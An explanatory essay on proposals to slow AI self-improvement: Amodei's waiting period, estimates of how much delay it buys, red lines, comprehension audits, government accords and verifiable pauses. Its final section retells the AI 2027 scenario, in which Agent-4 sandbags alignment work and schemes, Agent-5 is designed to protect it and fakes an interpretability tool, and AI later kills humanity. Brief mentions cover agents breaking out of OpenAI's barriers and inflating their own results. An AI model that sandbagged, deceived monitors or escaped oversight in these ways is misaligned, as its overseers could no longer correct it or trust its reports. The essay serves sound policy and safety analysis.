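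Amodei thought that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers had little misbehaviour to study and could not have used the time well. By 2026 there was plenty to study, and he argued that companies could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability and they used that time to work on alignment.

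### What would have to wait

The November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement (the waiting period), and limits on the pace of the frontier as a whole. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article on the plan.

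Amodei sees nothing remarkable in routine help from AI, such as writing code to filter data. But he thinks AI may soon be able to build its own successors with no person intervening or understanding the work, and that any company would be unwise to allow this. The waiting period restricts a new model's use by date, so nobody has to sort research tasks into safe and dangerous ones. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which the restriction covers any frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer. During the wait, the company could continue its research with older models.

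During the wait, other parts of the law would require the company to assess the new model's alignment and the company's own monitoring and security before using the model internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and the embedded evaluators would check whether the company's safeguards worked as it described. Sixty days may not be long enough for all this. METR's review of Anthropic's July models took sixteen weeks to appear, which is longer than even a 90-day wait.

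Earlier in November, LessWrong contributor annawang (2026) had worked out a similar rule in more detail in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and the waiting period would start that day. The period might be 10 days at first and later rise to 90. Until it ended, the company could use that version only for safety testing, though it could continue training the model. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for example to counter a harmful model that was already causing damage.

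This version of the rule also deals with the possibility that a company could try to avoid the wait by improving its AI in many small steps, none of them significant. Under annawang's rule, a family of models is covered as soon as one version is substantially more capable than the last model to *complete* a wait, so small steps would add up.

Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, but doesn't argue, that people can build powerful AI safely. The complaint is fair, and the point matters a great deal to the choice between a wait and a pause, because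 if careful engineering can't make the next few generations of AI safe, approaching them more slowly only postpones the harm.

### Fourteen days and six weeks

Anthropic immediately adopted a shorter version of the rule. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security staff may use it from the start. Amodei described the wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he may lengthen it over time.

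The company had also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. During the delay it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to Parekh, it was moving over a hundred technical staff to safety and security, in addition to dozens who had already moved. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's condition for extending the delay: "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January."

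Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay is a substantial commercial sacrifice but probably does little to slow self-improvement. A model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Eli Lifland, who works there, thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continued, so the postponed run can use whatever the company learned in the meantime. Lifland estimates that Anthropic would gain about four weeks if it kept up the 14-day wait throughout a takeoff.

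### How much time a wait would buy

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated that the proposed law would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days with a 60-day wait and by 37 days with a 14-day wait. They concluded that Amodei's proposals, in their current form, would not provide the extra year or two he had hoped for.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's findings on Anthropic to forecast two milestones. At the first, a company would rather have AI do all its research than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. At the second, AI matches or beats top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. All the forecasters expected the first milestone in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down substantially. They also used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model,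 a simulation in which better AI speeds up AI research and the research produces better AI.

Under a 60-day wait, research would always use AI that was at least 60 days old. That AI would be only slightly behind the newest, so research would slow down but not stop. A simple calculation, much cruder than the group's model, illustrates this. Suppose AI already makes research twice as fast as people could manage alone, and the speed doubles again with each advance that would take people alone a year. Without a wait, after about 258 days the newest AI would be good enough to make research a hundred times as fast as people could manage alone.

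If every version must be 60 days old before researchers may use it, they at first work about a fifth more slowly than they otherwise would. As progress speeds up, the gap in ability between the newest AI and the one they may use grows much larger. When the newest AI could make research twelve times as fast, they are using one that makes it less than seven times as fast. AI reaches the hundredfold level after about 396 days, 138 days later than it would without the wait.

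| Length of wait | Delay in this simple calculation | Gould and Bostock's delay | Lifland's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 42 days | 37 days | About 4 weeks |
| 60 days | 138 days | 126 days | 3.5 to 5 months, for waits of 60 to 90 days |

The last two columns measure slightly different things, since Gould and Bostock estimated the delay to superintelligence and Lifland estimated the delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. But the results are close. In each case the delay is longer than the wait itself, because delaying one improvement also delays the next. Much of the extra time comes near the end. In Lifland's model, the wait delays the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

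Amodei describes the wait as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". It works more like the delayed neutrons in Fermi's pile, because it lengthens the time between generations without reducing how much each one adds. An explosive process would still explode, but more slowly. In Burtsev's model, with a reproduction number of 1.2 and three-month development cycles, adding 60 days to each cycle raises the minimum time for a laboratory's lead to double from about 11 months to about 19.

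### Assumptions behind the 126 days

Lifland's estimate assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's wording covers only significantly stronger models. If companies could use the smaller upgrades immediately, their researchers would work with newer AI and the delay would shrink.

A wait would add a similar number of days whether the feedback is strong or somewhat weaker. If the speed of research in the simple calculation doubles with every *two* years' worth of unaided progress, the takeoff lasts about 516 days instead of 258, but a 60-day wait adds about 160 days instead of 138. The added days would make up a much larger share of the time available in the faster takeoff.

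The forecast date is far less certain than the delay. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running, improves over time. In November a contributor to LessWrong built a variant that divides this into two skills. The first is predicting which small-scale results will hold up at large scale, which AI can practise because it gets clear feedback. The second is recognising whether a better score means a better model, which is much harder to check. AI overtakes top experts in June 2027 if both skills improve equally fast, and in February 2029 if the second improves at a sixth of that rate. This assumption alone moves the date by 20 months, almost five times as far as a 60-day wait would. Epoch AI's agents inflated their own results by choosing the best of many runs, which is some evidence that the second skill lags behind.

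Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts the model's last stage. He points out that METR measured progress in automating AI research, and that automating this research may not lead quickly to superintelligence if AI companies also need data from other fields. In that case a wait might delay superintelligence by less than 126 days, because collecting the data would delay the companies anyway.

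### Too short, or only for some

Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. The AI Futures Project had earlier suggested that only AIs trained at least nine months earlier should take part in AI research. He and his colleagues think getting the risk very low would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. They would pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate. If China refused, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

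According to Parekh's account of the essay, that lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. A delay of 126 days would use up between a third and two thirds of it, so the United States could wait that long without losing its lead, but not several times as long. Amodei proposes tightening export controls on the chips and equipment that China needs, and he thinks the current lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees. But if Lifland is right that safety research needs many years, no plausible export control would provide enough time, and Amodei has given little reason to think the research needs only one or two.

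The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was appalled by the 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that Claude would go through six more generations before Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, and he assumes for the sake of argument that no progress happens during them. Even this seems too favourable to Anthropic, given Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days. Häggström's main objection is moral. He argues that a company that might destroy the world should delay doing so whenever it can, whatever its rivals do, and that it could also choose not to build the AI.

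Amodei calls Anthropic's 14-day wait a first small step, and Lifland sees some value in practising the technique before it matters more. A company that has never kept its researchers from using its best model doesn't know which teams will ask for exceptions or how to detect forbidden use. The need to learn these things justifies a short wait only at first.

The company is cautious about going further because of its competitors. On Gould and Bostock's figures, a developer that waited alone would lose about a month over a takeoff with a 14-day wait and four months with a 60-day wait. The leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the leader could lose its whole lead with the longer wait. Its rivals would reach superintelligence no later than before, so waiting might achieve little unless it persuaded them to wait too. Amodei therefore wants a law that binds everyone near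 the frontier. He also notes that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, was unconvinced by the September essay and asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down. They don't need it, as Anthropic's 14-day wait shows. The main obstacle is that a company that slows down can't make others do the same.

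Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the industry it should restrain, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Whether a waiting period would protect the leading companies depends on how the law defined a stronger model. If officials compared each new model with the best in the industry, usually only the leader would have to wait, and its rivals would gain on it. If they compared it with the developer's own previous model, every covered company would wait and the ranking would probably stay the same. Sacks's charge is more plausible for the other requirements, because a start-up nearing the frontier would have to pay for assessments and host evaluators just as it became a serious competitor.

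The media scholar Dave Karpf has a different worry about self-interest. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he observes that Amodei called for a slower race while his own company was winning and preparing to sell shares. Even if Amodei's concern is genuine, Karpf does not want the industry to regulate itself. This objection counts against relying on Anthropic's voluntary wait, but it supports a compulsory one that a public agency could lengthen.

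### When the wait ends

The waiting period relies on an unusually simple signal, the completion of a training run. That has a date, so nobody has to estimate a reproduction number or establish whether progress has doubled. Officials would still have to decide which models were significantly stronger, but if they wrongly included a harmless model, its developer would lose only 60 days of using it for research.

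California Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 on 8 December 2026. The bill would count the waiting period from the developer's last change to a model's weights, but does not yet specify how long the period would last. During that period, the largest developers could train the model further, evaluate it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier research.

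The bill exempts models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill but warn in *Analyzing SB 27* that a newly trained model below this limit can probably already beat a larger one that is several months old. A company could then do its research with new small models and never wait. Start-ups could also use a large developer's newest model for research without waiting, and their results might reach the developer.

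A bigger weakness is that a waiting period ends without anyone having to approve the model. Yudkowsky's improvements counter stopped the machine until a programmer approved the changes. But if the testers find nothing, run out of time or can't agree, the company may still use the model to build its successor once the waiting period ends.

Amodei's proposal does not specify what finding during the wait would lead to a refusal. His other principles would let the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, and would stop models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Officials would therefore face, under a deadline, the arguments about thresholds that the waiting period had let them avoid. Lifland thinks such contested judgements are unavoidable given the state of risk assessment, but he would still rather leave them to a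 government than to the companies.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has proposed an amendment that would supply part of the missing test. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) argues that no model should help build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. Patel reasons that if a company doesn't trust its safeguards enough to let customers use a model, it should not trust that model with the far more dangerous job of making the next one. The public version could refuse to do frontier AI research, to keep foreign rivals from benefiting.

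Patel's rule would also expose each model to millions of people who might notice something that the company's testers had missed. It would not catch everything, because a model could behave well with customers and still sabotage research that nobody outside the company sees. The rule would also restrict Anthropic now, because in November the company paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Anthropic's own rule lets a model that the company considers unready for the public start work on its successor after 14 days, which Patel's rule would forbid.

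## Rules that forbid self-improvement without approval

A red line is a rule that forbids an activity, either outright or without explicit approval. Under a red line that requires approval, a company may not use its new model to build the next one until somebody says yes, whereas a waiting period lets it proceed unless somebody objects in time. Chinese and Western scientists drew a red line for self-improvement in March 2024, when they met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) states that no AI should "be able to" replicate or upgrade itself unless people have explicitly approved the step and are assisting with it. The rule also covers creating new systems "of similar or greater abilities", so it applies to a model that builds its successor as well as to one that edits its own code.

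The scientists wanted governments to register large training runs and to make access to global markets depend on meeting common standards. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the line. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* extends this duty to every system that frontier companies "develop or deploy", which would include models they never release. On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials. The officials were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, but this did not commit them to anything.

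### What the rule would forbid today

The Beijing rule requires both approval and assistance, but Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) omit assistance when they quote it in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. If approval alone were enough, a chief executive could comply indefinitely by approving a fully automated laboratory once. The assistance requirement rules out such a laboratory because no person would be taking part. The full wording therefore forbids recursive self-improvement as Anthropic defines it, with full autonomy, no matter who approves it.

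In 2026, people at the leading companies still approve and assist with AI self-improvement, at least formally. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines what Anthropic means when it says that Claude "leads" 26% of its research. When Claude leads, it completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. This seems to satisfy the Beijing rule, but the person doesn't have to understand the output.

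How much the rule forbids depends on what a person has to approve. It forbids almost nothing that companies do now if one approval can cover a whole training run, but a good deal if somebody has to examine each change, because engineers already approve more code than they can read. Bodkin and colleagues, who consider approval meaningless without understanding, quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying he barely looks at raw code any more.

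The words "be able to" make the requirement stricter still, because a company would have to ensure that its AI could not improve itself without permission, even if the AI had never tried. OpenAI could hardly have promised that, since its agents got past its barriers in July and again in September 2026.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, aims to find thresholds that developers and governments could act on through its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*. It counts a system as self-improving only if the system makes itself meaningfully more capable and then uses the improved version to make further improvements. The institute expects this to come from a build-up of better models, tools and ways of connecting agents rather than a single breakthrough. It finds broad agreement that the risk is serious but no consensus on what should trigger closer monitoring or a pause.

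Krystal Jackson, who directs the institute's AI security research, began its series on thresholds with *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*. Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The second question is promising because the danger depends on how a laboratory uses a model as well as on what the model can do. A model that suggests code to an engineer is much less worrying than the same model with the power to start training runs and judge the results. A rule could forbid particular arrangements, such as letting one AI both write a change to the training code and approve it. Inspectors could check this without measuring the rate of progress, though Anthropic's use of Claude to review code that Claude wrote would be an obvious point of dispute.

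### Examining the people who approve

Bodkin and colleagues proposed their comprehension audits in October 2026 to give "human approval" a definite meaning. An audit tests the people responsible for a piece of research, and it works roughly as follows:

1. Auditors spend months inside the company, following its research. They pick one contribution, such as a new dataset or a change to the way a model is trained. It may include hundreds of agent runs, but whoever directed them and accepted the results answers for all of it.
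2. The auditors study the code, experiments and records of decisions before telling the team.
3. They then call a meeting at short notice, so that the team has no time to learn the work afresh. The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to ninety minutes. Team members may use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions.
4. For each important aspect, at least one person must show an adequate understanding. The team needs a thorough knowledge of the design, the code and the process, and a good grasp of the results. Nobody has to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, beyond what the industry in general understands.
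5. The auditors pass the work, pass it on conditions or fail it. After a failure, the company may not release any system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team has made good the gap.

A unit responsible for repeated failures would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw the affected releases. Teams could appeal to a review board, but the restrictions would stay in force during the appeal. Managers would not be allowed to punish individuals for a poor result, since people who feared for their jobs would have more reason to cheat.

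Auditors could examine only a sample of a laboratory's work. If teams fail to understand a quarter of their contributions, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one case. If they fail to understand one in twenty, 17 audits have only a 58% chance, and it takes 90 to reach 99%. Random audits are therefore good at detecting a general decline but could easily miss one badly understood change to a critical system. To find such changes, auditors would have to look for warning signs, such as large changes that nobody discussed.

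To see whether human attention is declining, Bodkin and colleagues studied public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's output of code rose by 183%. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate where the researchers could detect AI's involvement, and to 46% where they could not. A rough calculation from these figures is that reviewers wrote perhaps 2 to 30% more comments than before, but on nearly three times as much code. Reviewers may have worked as hard as before without keeping up with the growth in code.

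Fewer comments could also mean that the code had improved, and public projects differ from a frontier laboratory's private work. But where the researchers detected no AI, the share of changes that got a formal review stayed at about 80% throughout. Someone who checked only whether a person had approved each change would have seen no problem, even though the attention behind each approval had apparently fallen by half.

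An audit of this kind could lower the reproduction number in Burtsev's model, while a waiting period would only lengthen the delay between generations. Strict audits would reduce χ, the share of AI's gains that reaches the next model, because work that nobody understood could not go into that model. This could push the reproduction number below 1, but it would also put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals did without audits.

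No laboratory has tried the idea yet. Bodkin and colleagues admit that their grading criteria are immature, and the pilot they propose would have no power to stop anything. The few qualified auditors depend on a handful of AI companies for access and often for income. Understanding a change also doesn't make it safe, since a team could explain every detail of one that makes the next model dangerous. The proposal's backers claim only that it would provide an early warning and a brake.

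Some researchers want to remove people from the process altogether. Bodkin and colleagues mention a start-up named Recursive and a separate research agenda for automating AI research without human inspection, and note that the proponents of both acknowledge that safety is an unsolved problem. Bodkin and colleagues think people should stay in charge until somebody makes a strong safety case for removing them. Like the Beijing scientists, they put the burden of proof on the developer.

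### What researchers think of red lines

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers about automated AI research. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. According to the paper's abstract, 20 of the 25 identified automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Bodkin and colleagues, reading a chart in the same paper, counted 14 who ranked it as a serious or primary risk.

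The interviews are more useful for the participants' reasons than for how many held each view, because the sample wasn't representative. The interviewers invited 182 people, and only 14% agreed to take part. They found seven of the 25 participants by searching the literature for phrases such as "intelligence explosion", so some were bound to take the subject seriously. Claude sorted the answers for the charts, and one author did the rest of the classification alone.

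Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement, but people raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews. Eleven participants mentioned a shortage of computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. One doctoral student thought that language models would struggle to produce ideas that change a field, partly because even experts can't recognise such ideas in advance. Academics were more sceptical than people at the companies, who mostly saw a clear path to automated research.

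Each group had an explanation for the other's opinion. Company researchers said they had repeatedly seen confident predictions of limits turn out false. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises in AI and to the companies' need to impress investors. One participant said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Both groups therefore have reasons to repeat their colleagues' views, so the split is weak evidence about which group is right.

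Participants also disagreed about red lines, and even supporters saw difficulties. The main one, according to a forecasting researcher, is that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. A ban on AI that improves itself covers the danger but is too vague to enforce, and one participant noted that it might apply to an ordinary compiler. A ban on models that exceed a certain benchmark score is easy to enforce, but it might block harmless models and allow dangerous ones that score lower.

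The companies' thresholds show the same trade-off. Anthropic moved from testing whether a model could copy itself to looking for a doubling of progress, which it struggles to measure. Comprehension audits avoid part of the problem because they test whether people still know what they are building, which matters in itself. But audit results can also stop reflecting the danger, for example if teams just become good at passing oral examinations.

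A crude red line may still be worth having. One former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", and trustworthiness matters a lot when executives will be deciding under commercial pressure. A crude rule is also more acceptable if, like a waiting period, it does little harm when it is wrong. Another participant worried that a line could be drawn too early, obstructing useful work, or too late to be useful.

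Almost all the participants favoured some form of transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds. They suggested compulsory reports on how far companies have automated their research, and more information about models used only internally. This would help to provide a signal, and governments could adjust the requirements as AI changes. But nobody would have the duty or the power to act on the reports, so transparency would not provide a procedure.

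### What governments have agreed

Governments have so far asked for less than the Beijing scientists did. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term that Trump had ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of its terms. Each company promises four layers of control:

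- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training as well as deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing independently;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The Accord covers models that the public has never seen, because its first layer includes training. But the terms that webindia123 reports name only cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems as dangers, and leave out self-improvement. The Accord also gives nobody outside the company the power to stop anything. The auditor checks whether a company's controls work as the company intended, so a laboratory could pass with AI doing all its research if that was what it intended.

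The Accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the promises into law. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei is clearly right where self-improvement is concerned, because the Accord has no signal for the switch moment and no rule for what to do when it comes.

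Earlier American arrangements focus on public release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements that let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before and after companies release them to the public. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House and the leading companies agreed on a further voluntary framework in August, but the government did not publish it. A test before public release comes too late to govern self-improvement if the company's researchers have already used the model for months.

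Some laws apply to what AI companies do internally, but they don't govern the decision to let an AI begin improving itself. Chan and colleagues cite California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European code of practice for general-purpose AI. They conclude that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover a company's use of AI in its own research or don't specify which indicators the company must report. A company can therefore comply without giving officials the figures they would need to recognise a takeoff. Amodei's proposed waiting period would restrict internal use directly, but in December 2026 it was still only a proposal.

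IFP, a think tank, recommends that Congress require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, and that it protect whistleblowers. Whistleblowers matter more here than in most industries because employees may be the only people who know about a dangerous model that is never released. IFP also wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. Chan and colleagues suggest going further by placing independent auditors inside some companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants.

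### A pause that others can check

If a company's research crossed a red line, its government could order it to stop, but rivals abroad could carry on. Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded laboratories in different countries would then have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who adjudicates, which Anthropic says any credible pause requires.

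All of these would be hard to arrange. If the trigger were a doubling of the pace of research, two honest laboratories could disagree about whether it had been reached, because METR's estimates for Anthropic varied widely with the method. An event would make a better trigger, such as the first frontier training run that no person approved.

Ending a joint pause would be more contentious than starting one. When OpenAI stopped work in September, it decided for itself when the gap was closed and resumed after eleven days. In a joint pause, the leading laboratory would want to resume as soon as its own safeguards were ready, and its rivals would have reason to find fault with them. An adjudicator would need access to every laboratory's secrets and the confidence of governments that distrust one another.

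Checking compliance is probably the hardest part. Anthropic notes that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and that their inputs have many other uses. A data centre that serves customers by day could run automated research on the same chips at night. Whoever secretly continued while the others paused might take the lead. Countries have verified arms agreements before, such as the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but the methods and trust took decades to build.

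Inspectors would also have to look beyond large training runs and the newest models, because automated research could continue with slightly older ones, as it could have during OpenAI's restrictions on Astra. Chan and colleagues propose closer oversight of the data centres that run automated research, and the ability to halt particular jobs there. Halting only those jobs would let a data centre keep serving hospitals and banks during a pause, which would make governments more willing to agree to one.

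A company could pause alone immediately. Anthropic thinks this would accomplish much less than a coordinated pause, because it would change which company leads without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. That is a fair description of the incentives, but every leading laboratory can make the same argument and wait indefinitely for the others.

The employees who signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 tried to break this deadlock by asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of pacing automated AI research. Because they did not ask for an immediate pause, people who disagree about how close a takeoff is could sign the same letter. The objection about timing also mostly doesn't apply to their request, since developing inspection methods too early wastes some money but doesn't block useful research, as a premature ban would.

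Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism for halting research might let a government slow down every company except one it favoured. Whoever had the authority to approve exceptions could use the same red line to stop a reckless laboratory or to give a president's friends the lead.

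## The committee vote in AI 2027 and the problem of who decides

Any rule that requires approval needs somebody to give it. The most detailed account of people making such a decision is in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional month-by-month story in which a committee votes on whether an American company should keep using an AI that may be working against the company.

AI 2027 is a fictional story based on a forecast. It extrapolates trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores through 2026, then gives best guesses about 2027. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It says the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower than described.

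### What OpenBrain has built by October 2027

OpenBrain, the fictional company in AI 2027, trains its models mainly to speed up AI research. AI 2027 measures this speedup with a research multiplier. At a multiplier of 10, a week of work with AI improves the company's algorithms as much as ten weeks without it. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress in the story and extra computing power accounts for the rest, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times as fast.

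| Date in the story | Model | Research multiplier | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Solves well-defined coding problems quickly but fails at simple long tasks |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Runs experiments almost as well as top experts, but chooses them only as well as a below-average company scientist |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Writes code better than any person |
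| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | Does most of the research |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Does AI research better than any person |

OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about fifty times as fast as a person. Together they do roughly as much thinking as 15 million researchers, but algorithms improve only fifty times as fast as usual because the company has too few chips to run all the experiments. At that rate, each week brings a year of ordinary progress in algorithms. If a committee took a month to decide, about four years' worth would happen in that time.

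In AI 2027, nobody votes on any of the steps by which AI begins improving itself. OpenBrain designs Agent-1 in the hope of starting an intelligence explosion, and by June 2027 the company's research would slow only by half if all its human researchers left. Self-improvement is under way long before anyone sets up a committee, so the committee has to decide whether to stop it.

In September the safety team begins to suspect Agent-4. Adding random noise to the model's workings makes it better at some alignment tasks. Noise should make a model worse, so the team wonders whether Agent-4 has been doing those tasks badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity also keep detecting thoughts about deception and AI takeover, sometimes when its work has nothing to do with either. In experiments with deliberately misaligned models, the team's methods cannot reliably detect or remove scheming.

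Less worried colleagues can explain all of this away. The probes often raise false alarms, AI research is full of unexplained oddities, and copies of Agent-3 read every line of code that Agent-4 writes. The experiments show that a scheming model could escape notice, but not that Agent-4 is scheming. AI 2027 tells the reader that it is. Agent-4's training rewarded success at difficult tasks but could check its honesty only in narrow areas, so it learned to value research and influence and to treat OpenBrain's rules as an annoyance. By this time it also runs the company's computer security.

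### Six votes to four

The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement. OpenBrain's leaders hesitate because DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. Then a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. The public is furious, Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee.

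Company leaders and several government employees sit on the committee. The worried researchers appear only as witnesses. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4 and that it might take over. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give away America's lead. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise, in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

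*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. By November Agent-5 understands the committee well enough to control what its members learn. It builds a tool for reading an AI's thoughts that gives accurate results in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. The committee is delighted and gives Agent-5 more freedom. According to the scenario, December is probably the last month in which people could have kept control. In 2030 the AI that eventually replaces Agent-5 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

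In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies from different weeks about the model's past work. The copies tell contradictory lies, which convinces OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, but its research multiplier is only 20, while Agent-4's had reached 70. The President makes up for the lost speed by closing five rival American projects and selling most of their chips to OpenBrain.

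The committee has the same evidence in both endings. It has ten voting members, and changing two votes makes the difference between human control and extinction. The decisive evidence, the contradictory lies, appears only after the vote to slow down, so a committee that required proof before stopping could never have obtained it. This is a good argument for making the first pause short and easy to start, since its main purpose would be to find out whether a longer one is necessary.

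Slowing down delays superintelligence by only about four months, from December 2027 to April 2028, which is close to the delay Gould and Bostock estimate for a 60-day waiting period. The question of whether to slow down comes up again in April, when some of the safety team beg for more time because AIs wrote most of the tests and safety arguments for the newest model. OpenBrain goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind. The model turns out to be safe this time, but AI 2027 acknowledges that this ending relies on optimistic technical assumptions. It considers the vote to slow down the better choice but doesn't recommend either ending as a plan.

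### What the story assumes

Some of the story's assumptions make the decision harder than it might be in reality. By Amodei's account, China was as much as six to twelve months behind in late 2026, so a real committee might have more time than OpenBrain's. But rival American companies were much closer. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) therefore gives OpenBrain two American competitors that are each only a month behind. It also changes the slowdown ending, in which OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down.

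The evidence could easily be weaker than in the story. AI 2027 calls it very plausible that nobody would catch a model like Agent-4, since it is better than people at the research needed to expose it. The evidence could also be clearer, as it was when OpenAI paused work in 2026 after its agents had broken out. The story is most useful for the cases in between, where informed people can disagree about the same evidence.

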